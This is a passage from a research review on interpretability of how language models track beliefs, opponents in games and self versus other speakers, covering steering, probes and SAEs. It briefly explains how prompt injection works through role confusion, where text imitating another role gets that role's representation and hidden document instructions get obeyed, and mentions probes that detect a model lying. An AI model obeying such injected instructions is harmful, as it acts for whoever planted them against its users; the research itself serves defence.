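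A head that carries the answer should have no effect, because the answer is the same in both prompts. A head that carries whether Alice is up to date should shift the answer to Juniper Lane. With $\ell$ for a street's logit before the patch and $\ell'$ for its logit afterwards, the score for this pair is

$$s = (\ell'_{\text{Juniper}} - \ell'_{\text{Elm}}) - (\ell_{\text{Juniper}} - \ell_{\text{Elm}})$$

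To find the heads that carry the answer, the researchers used pairs in which Alice's knowledge stayed the same but the streets changed places.

The two searches found largely different heads. The divergence heads were mainly in layers 29–35 of 48, and the answer heads were in layers 36–46. When both properties changed together, a head's effect was close to the sum of its two separate effects, with a correlation of 0.98 across heads. Gemma-2-27B gave a similar result. The model seems to first determine whether Alice's belief is out of date, then retrieve the old or new location.

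To compare the tasks, the researchers correlated the scores of all 1,920 heads in one task with their scores in another:

| Tasks compared | Heads for divergence | Heads for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and photograph | 0.763 | 0.957 |
| Belief and code | 0.867 | 0.706 |
| Photograph and code | 0.851 | 0.721 |

Only 49 heads had a statistically significant effect in the search for belief divergence, so these correlations mainly show that the same few dozen heads stand out in each task. For divergence, the heads' effects on belief stories correlate even more strongly with their effects on Python programs than with their effects on stories about photographs, which is hard to explain by memorised versions of the Sally story.

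The same heads could still carry different signals in different tasks, so the researchers also steered 22 of the belief-divergence heads. For each head and task, they computed the average difference between its outputs on diverged and up-to-date prompts. They then took the difference vector from one task and added it to the head's output in another. All vectors added in a given task had the same length, so any difference in effect came from their direction.

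On belief prompts, directions from photographs shifted the answer by 23.2 logits relative to random directions, compared with 20.9 for directions from beliefs and 15.6 for directions from code. Assigning the directions to the wrong heads produced an effect within one logit of zero. Transfer to the other tasks was weaker. On photograph prompts, belief directions had 68% of the effect of photograph directions, and code directions had 23%. On code prompts, belief and photograph directions had less than 40% of the effect of code directions. The heads therefore share only part of their signal across tasks.

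Steering also changed where the later heads attended. Before the edit, they attended mostly to the old location in false-belief stories and to the current one in true-belief stories. Subtracting or adding the average difference in activations between the two kinds of stories reversed this pattern. Restoring the heads' original queries removed 58% of the effect on answers to true-belief stories, but only 21% of the effect on false-belief stories. The signal therefore works partly by directing attention, but some of its effect must arise another way.

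### What the shared heads leave open

If Qwen had circuitry specific to minds, we would expect some attention heads to matter for Alice's belief but not for a photograph or a copied list. The researchers found no such heads, and a direction taken from photographs shifted the model's answers about beliefs at least as well as one taken from beliefs. These results weaken the argument that a model needs circuitry specific to minds to pass false-belief tests.

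*Mechanist* (2026) identifies "belief heads" in Pythia and OLMo models and shows that masking them disrupts belief-related abilities more as those abilities develop in training. But a head can matter for beliefs and still do a more general job. The 22 heads in Qwen would also look like belief heads if they hadn't been tested on photographs and code.

Mind-specific processing could still occur earlier in the network. The patches in Qwen changed only the final token, where the model produces its answer. Before that, the model must infer from "she drives past" and "is unable to see the truck" that Alice doesn't know about the move. For a photograph, it only has to determine whether the picture was taken before the move, and for code it has to determine what `.copy()` does. These inferences start from different information, even if their results end up in the same heads. The visibility lookback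 that Prakash and colleagues describe may be one such earlier step.

The stories always mention the outdated location first, so a head that tracks order of mention could be mistaken for a divergence head. In the code task, the researchers could vary position separately, and the heads' outputs tracked whether the list was a copy much more closely than they tracked position. Patching still had about 89–99% of its usual effect when the right answer was in the same place in both programs. Position is therefore an unlikely explanation for the code results, and the overlap between tasks makes it a less likely explanation for the belief results.

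A copied list can differ from the original in one element and agree in the rest. In a second set of programs, Sahin and colleagues asked about both kinds of elements. The heads distinguished copies from aliases even when the relevant element had not changed, and there was no significant sign that they tracked the changed element separately. The "divergence" they represent may therefore be that `b` is a separate record, rather than that it is wrong about the value in question. This is less certain than the main result, because the heads' outputs matched token position even more closely in these programs.

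If beliefs work the same way, the heads might respond whenever Alice has lost sight of the truck, even if it never moves. Her belief would still be true but no longer connected to the truck. A story in which she drives away and the truck stays where it is would test this.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which one part of the model's processing holds a value, such as a location, and a separate router selects whether the answer follows the character's belief or reality. If a story directly states what a character believes, the model reaches the same value without a lookback. The paper does not settle whether the model represents beliefs in the philosophical sense.

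Every story in the Qwen study has one character and one change, so the results don't show what the model does when Alice thinks that Bob thinks the truck has moved, or when someone gives her wrong directions afterwards.

### Steering models towards better answers

Bortoletto and colleagues produced some of the largest improvements from steering. They averaged the difference between a model's activations for correct and incorrect answers to belief questions, then added this vector to the residual stream. In the chat version of Llama-2-13B, the share of stories for which the model answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions correctly rose from 47% to 91%. Accuracy rose on both versions, so a push towards the outdated location can't explain the improvement.

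The same vector also helped with related tasks. The share of stories that the model got right in both versions rose from 38% to 54% when it had to predict what a character would do, and from 31% to 87% when it had to infer a belief from an action. However, a vector computed from correct and incorrect answers could make a model better at following any story, not only at taking someone's perspective. The transfer from photographs to beliefs in Qwen makes that a serious possibility.

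*Decomposing Theory of Mind* (Chulo and Joshi, 2026) used the same method on Gemma-3-4B. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and other mental states to someone. On 1,000 false-belief questions, steering raised accuracy from 32.5% to 46.7%. Each question had two options, so the steered model still did worse than random guessing. Steering corrected 217 answers, but the net gain was 142, so it must also have made 75 correct answers wrong. The test included no true-belief questions, so the whole improvement could come from a weaker preference for answers that match the current state of the world.

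Chulo and Joshi also trained probes for 45 mental activities, such as perceiving emotions and questioning assumptions, on short texts written by the same model. Steering raised the readings of several emotion probes and lowered those of some analytical ones. They conclude that emotional processing mediates the improvement. But adding a vector to the residual stream changes the reading of any probe that isn't perpendicular to it, whether or not the change helps with the answer. To show mediation, they would have to block the change in the emotion directions and find that the improvement disappears.

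*CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) uses conversations in which people negotiate or try to persuade each other. One copy of a model reads the conversation. A second copy receives the first copy's activations from a single layer and answers questions about what the speakers believe, want or intend. With Llama-3-8B, the second copy identified one negotiator's beliefs 24% of the time using activations from layer 0, and 9% of the time using those from layer 24. The researchers conclude that early layers encode most of the information about mental states. However, layer 0 activations are still close to the words of the conversation, so the second copy may be working out the beliefs itself.

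CoSToM then adjusts the early layers of the first copy until the second one answers correctly. CoSToM calls this steering, but it is a form of fine-tuning. It made what the speakers wanted much easier to read from the model, with accuracy at layer 24 rising from 2% to 51% for one negotiator. Human ratings of the social reasoning in the model's replies also rose, from 0.165 to 0.485 on a scale from 0 to 1. So training on mental states can improve a conversation, but these results don't show whether the original model had a direction for beliefs.

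### How "thinks" shifts the answer

Some of a model's success on these questions may come from a single verb. Rivière, Jones and Trott, whose finding about "thinks" affects how prompts should be worded, followed models through their training. In one of their stories, David puts some wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge. The prompt ends with either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". These are the average accuracies of Olmo 2 13B over its pretraining:

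| What David knows | "thinks" | "goes to get" |
|---|---|---|
| He missed the move | 67.5% | 29.5% |
| He saw the move | 50.3% | 78.1% |

In the second row, a wrong answer means "garage". So with "thinks", the model preferred the garage in 67.5% of stories if David missed the move and in 49.7% if he saw it. Without the verb, the figures were 29.5% and 21.9%. The verb affected the answers more than whether David saw the move. These averages include early training, when the model could do little, so they understate its final ability. Later training improved its answers about false beliefs in prompts without "thinks", but the verb still had an effect.

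The model made a stranger mistake about Marta. She moved the wine to the fridge herself, so she must know it is there. Yet after "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the fully pretrained model ranked "garage" above "fridge". It was also more likely to give the wrong location for Marta if David had missed the move. A signal that David is mistaken seems to have affected the answer about Marta. The model could usually report where the wine was at the start and end of the story, though.

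This doesn't undermine the comparison between beliefs, photographs and code, because that study's belief questions ask where Alice would go or what someone would say, without using "thinks" or "believes". But many BigToM questions ask directly what a character believes. A steering vector that increases a model's response to belief verbs could improve its score on false beliefs without helping it track who saw what.

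### What an SAE would have to find

The results from Qwen suggest looking for a latent that is active at the final token when a record no longer matches the world, whether that record is a false belief, an old photograph or a copied list. Suppressing the latent should change the model's answer to the current value in all three tasks. Such a latent could be essential for predicting what Anna will do, but it wouldn't be specific to social reasoning.

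The choice of layer would matter when training an SAE. Sahin and colleagues added four times the average activation difference between false and true beliefs to the residual stream after layer 41 on true-belief prompts. Accuracy fell from 92.9% to 64.4%, but a control direction computed from shuffled labels also lowered it, to 78.2%. Subtracting the difference on false-belief prompts reduced accuracy only from 96.9% to 94.2%. Editing the 22 heads was much more effective, perhaps because some of the heads that retrieve the answer have already acted by layer 41. An SAE trained on the residual stream at about layer 35 would have a better chance of capturing the signal while it can still affect the answer.

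The lookback results suggest looking instead for latents that link a character to a state. An SAE can't have a separate latent for every possible belief, but it could have latents for the second character or the second object. At the word "coffee", a few of these could link the drink to Carla. Their labels would probably mention lists or word order, so a search for social features would miss them. Researchers could test these latents by setting them to the values they have when "coffee" belongs to the first character, then checking whether the model attributes the coffee to Bob.

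It's also possible that neither kind of latent represents a belief on its own. To predict where Anna will look, a model must represent both that her information is out of date and where she last saw the keys. It could combine the two only when a question requires it, without forming a latent for "Anna wrongly thinks the keys are in the drawer". Removing either latent would then impair reasoning about beliefs, along with other tasks that use the same latent.

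Stories with two characters could distinguish some of these possibilities. If Anna misses the move and Ben sees it, a latent for "somebody is mistaken" should be active whether the question is about Anna or Ben, while a latent for "the person in question is mistaken" should be active only when the question is about Anna. Olmo's error about Marta shows why this distinction matters, since a model could represent that the story contains a false belief but attach it to the wrong person.

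A latent specific to minds is more likely to appear earlier, at the words that describe what a character can see. A suitable control would replace Alice with a webcam that loses its connection before the truck drives away. Both have an outdated view of the street for the same reason, but only Alice has a belief about it. A latent that responds when Alice can no longer see the street, but not when the webcam disconnects, would be a much better candidate for a social feature than any latent at the final token, provided the result holds across many wordings.

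## How models predict what a partner or opponent will do

In a repeated game, a model has to predict another player's move every round from that player's earlier moves, whereas in a story it has to answer one question about what a character believes. The correct prediction of a move is usually a probability, which researchers can calculate exactly for simple opponents.

### A forecast with an exact answer

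We want the probability of each action $a$ that the other player might take next, given the history $h$ of the game. One way to find it is to consider several types of player, $z$, and weight each type's behaviour by how likely that type is:

$$P(a \mid h) = \sum_z P(a \mid z, h)\,P(z \mid h)$$

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A well-known strategy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's previous move.

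Suppose a partner is equally likely to be playing tit-for-tat or choosing at random, and four of its moves in a row copy the player's previous move. Tit-for-tat would always do this, while a random partner would do it with probability $(1/2)^4 = 1/16$. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{tit-for-tat} \mid h) = \frac{\frac12 \cdot 1}{\frac12 \cdot 1 + \frac12 \cdot \frac{1}{16}} = \frac{16}{17} \approx 0.94$$

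If the player has just cooperated, the partner will cooperate with probability 16/17 + 1/17 × 1/2 = 33/34, or about 0.97. If the player has just defected, the probability is 1/34, or about 0.03.

These values can serve as known targets for a probe and as a check on SAE latents. They also separate the partner's type from the forecast, which are easy to confuse. A latent for the forecast should change sharply with the player's last move, while a latent for the partner's type should stay the same. The player's moves need to vary, because tit-for-tat looks the same as unconditional cooperation against a player who always cooperates.

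A latent that only counts copied moves would also correlate with the probability that the partner is playing tit-for-tat. Researchers could rule this out by changing the other possible partner. If that partner copies 75% of the time instead of 50%, the same four moves make tit-for-tat only 76% likely. A model that accounts for this change should assign tit-for-tat a lower probability, although the count is the same.

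### Agents that learn to adapt

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small sequence models on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and the rest against fixed players. Each fixed player had a set probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents had to work out from the moves whom they were facing.

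Agents trained in this mixed population learned to cooperate with each other. The agents defected when the researchers told them who their partner was or trained them only against another learner. Further experiments suggest why the mixed population led to cooperation. An agent trained only against fixed players adapted to each opponent within a game. This made it easy to exploit, and a second agent learned to push it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two of these exploitative agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

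The study measured moves and payoffs, which don't reveal whether an agent has a separate variable for its partner. Tit-for-tat also responds differently to different partners, but it uses only the partner's last move. One of the two training methods makes a partner variable more likely, because it trains the model to predict the whole sequence of actions, observations and rewards. The exact forecast for a fixed player is simple to compute. Each of the player's five probabilities is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1, so a player who has cooperated $k$ times in the $n$ rounds that followed a particular outcome will cooperate the next time it occurs with probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$. For example, a player who has cooperated three times out of three will do so again with probability 0.8. Researchers could use a probe to look for this number in the model.

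*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) examines agents that play a cooperative cooking game. From an agent's activations, a linear classifier could distinguish whether its partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training. The classifier might only be detecting the state of the kitchen, which is different when the partner is clumsy. But in one particular state, the agent still acted differently depending on its partner. It put its onion in the pot that a well-trained partner would also fill, but used another pot if the partner was less trained.

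Some researchers build a partner representation into the model. *Dreaming Of Others* (2026) gives an agent's internal model separate parts for the environment and a teammate, and trains the second part to predict the teammate's next action. *TOM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) trains the language model Qwen3-8B to produce ten vectors that match its partner's hidden states while the partner reasons. This raised its average score in the cooking game from 94.7 to 106.7, compared with 117.7 for a model given the partner's actual plans. These systems can't show that such a representation arises by itself, but they could serve as test cases for SAEs because researchers know where the information is.

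### Predicting oneself together with others

A player's best move may depend on what the other player expects it to do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. Such an agent has one probability distribution over possible "universes", each of which includes the agent's own behaviour. Its own choice can therefore be evidence about what a similar agent will choose.

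Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that thinks its partner will make the same choice with probability $c$ expects $3c$ from cooperating and $c + 5(1-c) = 5 - 4c$ from defecting. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when $c$ is above 5/7, or about 0.71. For two identical copies of an agent, $c$ is close to 1. In classical game theory, defecting is still the rational choice in that case, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

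Meulemans and colleagues prove that their idealised agents' predictions converge to the truth if the true universe is among those the agents consider possible. They didn't examine a trained network's activations, but a language model, like their agents, uses one predictor for its own words and other people's. If it reasons about similar agents in this way, the same directions could encode forecasts of its own move and its partner's. Removing those directions would then impair both forecasts, so it might be impossible to separate co-agent prediction from the self-model.

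### Reading an opponent from a language model

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) applied linear probes to three open models, the largest of which was Llama 3.1 70B. The models played repeated games with two actions, a form of poker, and The Chameleon, in which every player except the chameleon knows a secret word and the chameleon's identity is hidden. The probes read the activations at the last token before the model chose its move. For four of the five hidden variables, including the opponent's card and the chameleon's identity, the probes were more accurate than the models' own statements.

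A probe could be doing the inference itself, so the researchers trained similar probes directly on the information in the prompt. These predicted the opponent's strategy, meaning how often it plays each action, almost as well as the probes on activations did, which is unsurprising because the strategy is close to a simple average of past moves. The prompt-based probes were near chance at predicting the opponent's type, so predicting type from activations is better evidence that the model computes something about its opponent. Probes on the larger models' activations were over 75% accurate when each type had one candidate strategy, but accuracy fell below 65% when each type had different strategies for "blue" and "red" rounds.

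The researchers also compared changes in these readings with Bayes' rule. They used the logarithm of the odds, to which each new move should add a fixed amount:

$$\log\frac{P(z \mid h_t)}{P(z' \mid h_t)} - \log\frac{P(z \mid h_{t-1})}{P(z' \mid h_{t-1})} = \log\frac{P(a_t \mid z)}{P(a_t \mid z')}$$

In the tit-for-tat example, each copied move adds log 2 to the log odds. A model that added only half as much would reach odds of 4 to 1 after four moves instead of 16 to 1, so its probability for tit-for-tat would be 0.8 instead of 0.94. Llama's updates were about the right size in early rounds but became too small later. In the repeated games, the correlation between actual and correct updates fell to less than half its initial value by round 10.

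The models often failed to act on information that the probes could decode. In about 95% of the repeated games, the best response to the probe's estimate of the opponent's strategy would have earned more than the model did. Sobotka and colleagues conclude that models convert their beliefs into actions poorly. However, the opponent's strategy is the one variable that the raw history of moves predicts almost as well as the probe does. The models may have stored the past moves without estimating the strategy, in which case the probe did the averaging. The researchers point out that a later layer could have decoded the same information as easily as the probe did, so the models still missed a chance to earn more.

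Steering in the probe's direction moved play towards the intended strategy in about 70% of the repeated games, where chance is 50%. This suggests the directions have a modest effect on play. The larger models chose the best response most often in the version of the game where probes were worst at identifying the opponent's type. These models may have worked directly from past moves and payoffs, without representing a type.

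A partner's type can also mean whether it is a human or an AI. Metzgar, in *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI*, told Llama-2-13B-Chat that it was talking to one or the other, although every partner was a language model. Probes identified the label with up to 79.5% accuracy. The best probe reached only 55% when "a human" or "an AI" was a meaningless code word, so the words alone can't explain the result. But the model also wrote differently to supposed humans, for example by asking more questions, which it didn't do with the code words. By the end of a conversation, the probe might be detecting that style instead of a belief about the partner. Steering towards "human" produced chattier replies, which fits either explanation.

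*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (November 2026) looks for concepts in a model's internal layers during 250 games against five kinds of opponent. It found that five of seven groups of concepts followed similar patterns whatever the opponent. The other two, exploitation and punishment, depended more on the opponent's strategy. For example, exploitation was least common against an opponent that always defected, which cannot be exploited. Most of the concepts found in a model during a game may therefore concern how it makes decisions in general.

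### Good play without good forecasts

In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) directly tested whether models that play well also understand their opponents. They used a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two options, in which the seeker wins a point by choosing the same option as the hider and loses one otherwise. The opponents are computer programs, the most sophisticated of which model how the other player learns. The researchers therefore know each program's true probability of choosing either option and, for some programs, what it predicts the language model will do.

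They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on good moves from past games. Against one of the sophisticated opponents, its average score over 50 rounds rose from −13.5 to +2.3 as seeker, and its average score as hider rose from −14.4 to −1.2. A second version, trained to write out its reasoning as well as its move, also played better. The mean squared error of its forecasts fell from 0.168 to 0.131, but always answering "50%" would have had an error of only 0.052. Its reports of what the opponent expected were also less accurate than a constant answer. This comparison is rough, because the forecasts came from six games and used a different response format from live play.

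A constant forecast of 50% is hard to beat because these opponents are often nearly random. An error of 0.052 means that their true probabilities were typically about 23 percentage points from 50%. A model that always forecasts 50% can look well calibrated without using any information about its opponent, so a study of SAE latents for forecasts should include this baseline.

Training on the true probabilities worked much better. When the prompt described the opponent's type and settings, the error fell from 0.081 to 0.010. In a later test, removing that description raised the error from 0.012 to 0.052, so the model had learned to use a description of its opponent more reliably than to infer one from the history. Leaving the description out of half the training examples reduced the error on histories alone by about 32%, but made forecasts for the simplest learning opponent worse.

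GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, showed a similar difference. It chose the best action 67% of the time, which rose to 96% when the researchers gave it the opponent's true beliefs. Asking it to report those beliefs itself did not reliably improve its forecasts, and its reports were less accurate than giving the same answer every time. The study didn't examine activations, so GPT-5.4 might represent its opponent better than it reports, as the models in Sobotka and colleagues' games seemed to.

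### Planting a hidden variable in ordinary text

Games have exact answers but unusually simple text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) shows how to get exact answers for text that looks ordinary. Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight decoder directions from a Gemma Scope SAE. At each token, the active direction had a 95% chance of staying the same and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours in a fixed ring. Jerpelea chose eight unrelated latents that were hard to notice in the text.

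Jerpelea then trained a new 12-layer transformer on the documents, without telling it about the steering. An ideal reader who knew the steered model and the rule for changes would assign probability $b_t(j)$ to direction $j$ after token $x_t$:

$$b_t(j) \propto P_j(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \sum_i b_{t-1}(i)\,T_{ij}$$

Here $P_j$ is the probability that the steered model gives the token when $j$ is active, and $T_{ij}$ is the chance of changing from $i$ to $j$. Each token is evidence, like a partner's move, and the sum allows for a change of type. If the partner in the earlier example had a 5% chance of switching between tit-for-tat and random play before the next round, the probability of tit-for-tat would fall from 0.94 to about 0.90.

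A linear probe on the new transformer's residual stream explained 49% of the variance in the ideal reader's probabilities. It identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal reader and 12.5% for random guessing. Much of this doesn't require knowing the ring, since a control model trained on text in which the active direction could change to any of the other seven reached 41% and 52% on the same documents. The two models did equally well before the first change in a document, when knowing the ring doesn't help. The difference between them therefore probably reflects what the first model learned about how the active direction changes. Its average activations for the eight directions also lie partly on a ring.

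The SAE supplied the planted directions. Jerpelea didn't train an SAE on the new transformer, so the study doesn't show whether SAE latents would track the probabilities. Jerpelea also didn't edit the activations to test whether the model uses those probabilities. The hidden variable was an arbitrary influence on the text, not an agent. But the same method could plant a partner's type by having a model write dialogues and steering only one speaker's lines. The latents of an SAE trained on the new model could then be compared with the exact probabilities for that speaker.

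*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) comes closer to such a comparison. Describing a distribution over three or more possibilities takes several numbers, so Levinson looked for groups of latents that might represent it together. On a small transformer trained on five known hidden variables, the method recovered all five, with an average $R^2$ of 0.61. In Gemma-2-9B, where the true probabilities are unknown, Levinson tested whether a group predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the group's best single latent did. Five of 13 groups passed on at least one of two sets of tokens, while none of three random groups did.

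One of the five groups seems to distinguish first-, second- and third-person text. Steering with it scored 0.42, only slightly above the best random group's 0.36, and a language model couldn't reliably recognise the second-person examples. Even if this interpretation is right, the group represents who a text is about or addressed to, not what that person will do.

### Skill, cards and deception

Chess models provide some of the clearest evidence that a network can learn a player's characteristics without labels. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model to predict the next character in records of 16 million human games. Weak and strong players choose different moves, so estimating a player's skill helps predict the next move. A linear probe on the trained model distinguished players rated below 1550 from those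 above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. A probe on a network with random weights reached 69.3%, so training added about 21 percentage points.

Karvonen also subtracted the average activation in games by weak players from the average in games by strong ones. Adding the resulting direction to the model's activations raised its win rate against a weak chess program from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. The random moves may look like bad play, leading the model to predict more bad moves unless it is steered. Because the model learned to predict both players' moves, the same direction might describe an opponent when the model forecasts a game and affect the model's own play when it takes part. The direction therefore isn't clearly a partner variable or a self-model.

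*Playing Dumb* (2026) uses SAEs to study Maia-2, a chess model that predicts what people of different skill levels would play. The researchers compared the latents, 16,384 per SAE, with 93 labelled chess concepts. But Maia-2 receives both players' skill levels as inputs (*Maia-2*, 2024), so it doesn't have to infer them. Latents that depend on skill would show how the model uses the skill levels it is given.

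In poker, both the opponent's cards and their style of play are hidden. *Emergent World Beliefs* (Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) trained a GPT-2-style model on over two million simulated hands. A nonlinear probe's output correlated at 0.59 with one player's chance of winning. That chance depends heavily on the player's own cards, so this is weak evidence that the model represents which cards the other players might hold.

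Research on deception games is often about detecting when a model is lying, rather than whether the model can detect another player's lies. *Telling FIBS* (2026) includes statements from games of Among Us, in which impostors hide among the crew, and labels them by the speaker's role and honesty. A probe trained on these labels could detect that a model is lying. The probes for the chameleon's identity come closer to measuring whether a model detects another player's deception.

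*Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (Chojnacki, 2025) makes the most direct use of SAEs in a social dilemma. Chojnacki gave Gemma-2B all 64 possible histories of a three-round prisoner's dilemma and steered its fourth move with individual latents. Adding the direction of a "sacrifice" latent reduced the average probability of defection to 22%, and subtracting it raised the probability to 69%. Latents for "green" and "blue", the words that stood for the two moves in the prompt, also had large effects. These latents change the model's own moves, but there is no evidence that they represent its partner.

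The same 64 histories could be a better test if the model forecast its partner's move instead of choosing its own. Strengthening a latent for "my partner plays tit-for-tat" should make the model predict that its partner will cooperate if the model just cooperated, and defect if it just defected. A latent that only makes cooperation, or the word "green", more likely would shift the forecast in the same direction in both cases.

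## How models mark themselves apart from others

To say that a latent is about a partner and not the model itself, researchers need to define "self", which can mean at least four things. Suppose a user asks Gemma for a story, and Gemma writes, "'I'm hungry,' said Poppy the dog." The current speaker is Poppy, because "I" refers to her. The role is the Assistant, because the sentence is in the Assistant's turn. The producer of the text is Gemma. "Self" can also mean the facts about Gemma, which are that it is a language model, that Google made it and that it doesn't eat. If the user pastes the sentence into the next message, the role changes to the user, but Gemma is still the producer of the text.

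A model could keep track of any of these without noticing its own internal states, which is a separate ability.

### The Assistant role

Li and colleagues, who gave models identical messages in the Assistant, user and system roles, looked for an internal mark on the Assistant's version. They call this mark a self-index and detect it by comparing distances between activations:

$$R_A = \frac{D_{US}}{(D_{AU} + D_{AS})/2}$$

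Here $D_{US}$ is the distance between the user and system versions of a message, and the other two terms are the distances from each of those to the Assistant version. If the user and system versions are 2 apart and the Assistant version is 8 from each, $R_A$ is 0.25. The corresponding ratios for the user and system versions are both 1.6, so the Assistant version differs most from the other two. A layer carries the self-index if $R_A$ is the smallest of the three ratios for at least 80% of the test messages. A model has a self-index if at least one layer after the first third of the network carries it.

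Thirteen of the 25 models had one, including all seven that recognised their own messages. If the two properties were unrelated, the probability that all seven would be among the thirteen would be 0.004. That calculation treats the models as independent, although several share a developer.

The mark also affects the model's predictions when nobody asks who wrote the message. The researchers compared next-token predictions at each token across the three versions. In models that recognised their own messages, predictions for the Assistant version typically differed from those for the user and system versions 5.1 times as much as those two differed from each other. The ratio was 1.3 in models that had the mark but didn't recognise their own messages, and 0.46 in models without the mark.

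Editing the mark on the Assistant's messages had already stopped the models from recognizing those messages as their own. The reverse edit gave a user's message the Assistant's values along the same eight directions per layer, and all seven model configurations became more likely to identify the message as their own. The effect ranged from 9% to 126% of the normal difference between the two roles.

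The mark also affects which role a model takes in a guessing game, not only how it answers questions about authorship. In the game, the writer of a message says they have chosen a secret number. The model should reply "Go ahead" if the message is in the Assistant's turn and guess the number if it is in the user's turn. In all five configurations that could play the game without edits, removing or adding the mark changed the model's role in the predicted direction, while random edits had almost no effect.

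The mark partly depends on formatting. The template for Qwen3.8-27B adds an empty reasoning block to the Assistant's messages. With that block removed and reasoning turned off, the probability that Qwen claimed its own message fell from 0.79 to 0.10, and the mark was absent from every layer after the first fifth. With reasoning turned on, Qwen still claimed 63% of its messages. Two other models have the mark although their templates add no such formatting, so formatting can't be the whole explanation.

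The messages were also neutral descriptions without the words "I" or "you", whereas real user messages differ in style from real model messages. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) trained probes on identical web text inside different role tags and found that style outweighs the tag when the two conflict. Text that imitates another role can therefore get that role's internal representation, which helps explain why models sometimes obey instructions hidden in a document.

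### Text the model produced

Without role markers, it is harder for a model to recognise its own writing. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, showed the model one text at a time and asked whether it had written it. In 57–66% of comparisons on three datasets, the model gave "Yes" a higher probability for its own text than for a person's text on the same task. It was near chance on a fourth dataset. The base model, which had no chat training, was at chance on all four.

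The model did much better when it was given two texts side by side, partly because its own texts tended to be longer. After the researchers equalised the lengths, it could still distinguish its writing from a person's, but it lost most of its ability to distinguish its writing from other chat models'. It may therefore rely more on the style that chat models share than on its own style.

The researchers then computed the average difference between the model's activations for its own texts and for human texts, using 290 pairs that the model had judged correctly. They removed the parts of this difference associated with answering "Yes" or saying "I". Adding the result at around layer 16 of 32 made the model claim to have written every text in the test, and subtracting it made the model deny having written any of them. Steering also worked when they applied it only to the text being judged and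 not to the answer.

Adding the direction at that layer didn't affect answers to an unrelated yes-or-no question, so it isn't just a direction for agreement. But because the comparison was with human writing, the direction could represent "an AI assistant wrote this" rather than "I wrote this". Adding it could also make the model claim to be something it isn't, which suggests that the direction overlaps somewhat with the facts the model represents about itself.

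### Present speakers and other speakers

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels it. They averaged the residual stream over those stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The resulting directions affect the model's behaviour. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity made it more likely to choose that activity, and adding the "hostile" direction made it less likely to.

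To separate two people's emotions, the researchers used dialogues in which a human and an AI assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion. They found a direction for each speaker's emotion on each speaker's turns, which gives four directions per emotion:

| | Assistant's emotion | Human's emotion |
|---|---|---|
| On the Assistant's turns | present speaker | other speaker |
| On the human's turns | other speaker | present speaker |

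Claude's directions for emotions depend on whether the one feeling the emotion is speaking, rather than on whether it is the Assistant or the human. For example, the direction for the Assistant's anger while the Assistant speaks is close to the one for the human's anger while the human speaks. The two directions for the anger of whoever isn't speaking are also similar to each other, and they are nearly perpendicular to the first two. If Claude used one set of directions for the Assistant's emotions and another for the human's, the two directions for the Assistant's anger would be similar regardless of who was speaking, as would the two for the human's.

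Random directions are usually nearly perpendicular too, so the near-perpendicularity means little on its own. The close match between the diagonal pairs is more informative. The 171 emotions were also related to each other in much the same way in both sets.

The researchers then replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2", and the new directions closely matched the old ones. The directions therefore cleanly separate the present speaker from the other speaker, rather than Claude from everyone else. When an angry user finishes and the Assistant begins to reply, information about the user's anger moves from the present-speaker direction to the other-speaker direction. Removing all the other-speaker directions would remove the representation of the Assistant's emotions during the user's turn but keep that of the user's emotions, so it wouldn't erase what Claude represents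 about other people's emotions.

The other-speaker directions also seem to include how the current speaker might react, so a direction for the user's anger during the Assistant's turn may partly represent a calming reply.

The researchers also looked for an emotional state that stays with a character throughout a conversation. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters hid their emotions or talked about other things. It picked the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with about 7% for random guessing. But the ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the dialogues. Claude may instead retrieve a character's emotion when it needs it. For instance, when a sentence referred back to a calm friend, the reading for "calm" rose again in the later layers.

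This is compatible with the self-index, which Li and colleagues found in other models, because a model could mark every message in the Assistant's turn and still use the same emotion directions for whoever is speaking.

### Assistants, personas and characters in an SAE

The studies described so far fitted directions to labelled examples. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) instead used SAEs to compare three settings in the chat model Gemma-3-4B. The model answered as the Assistant, played a persona (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or Poppy the dog), or wrote a story. The dataset had 42,500 samples, all involving emotions.

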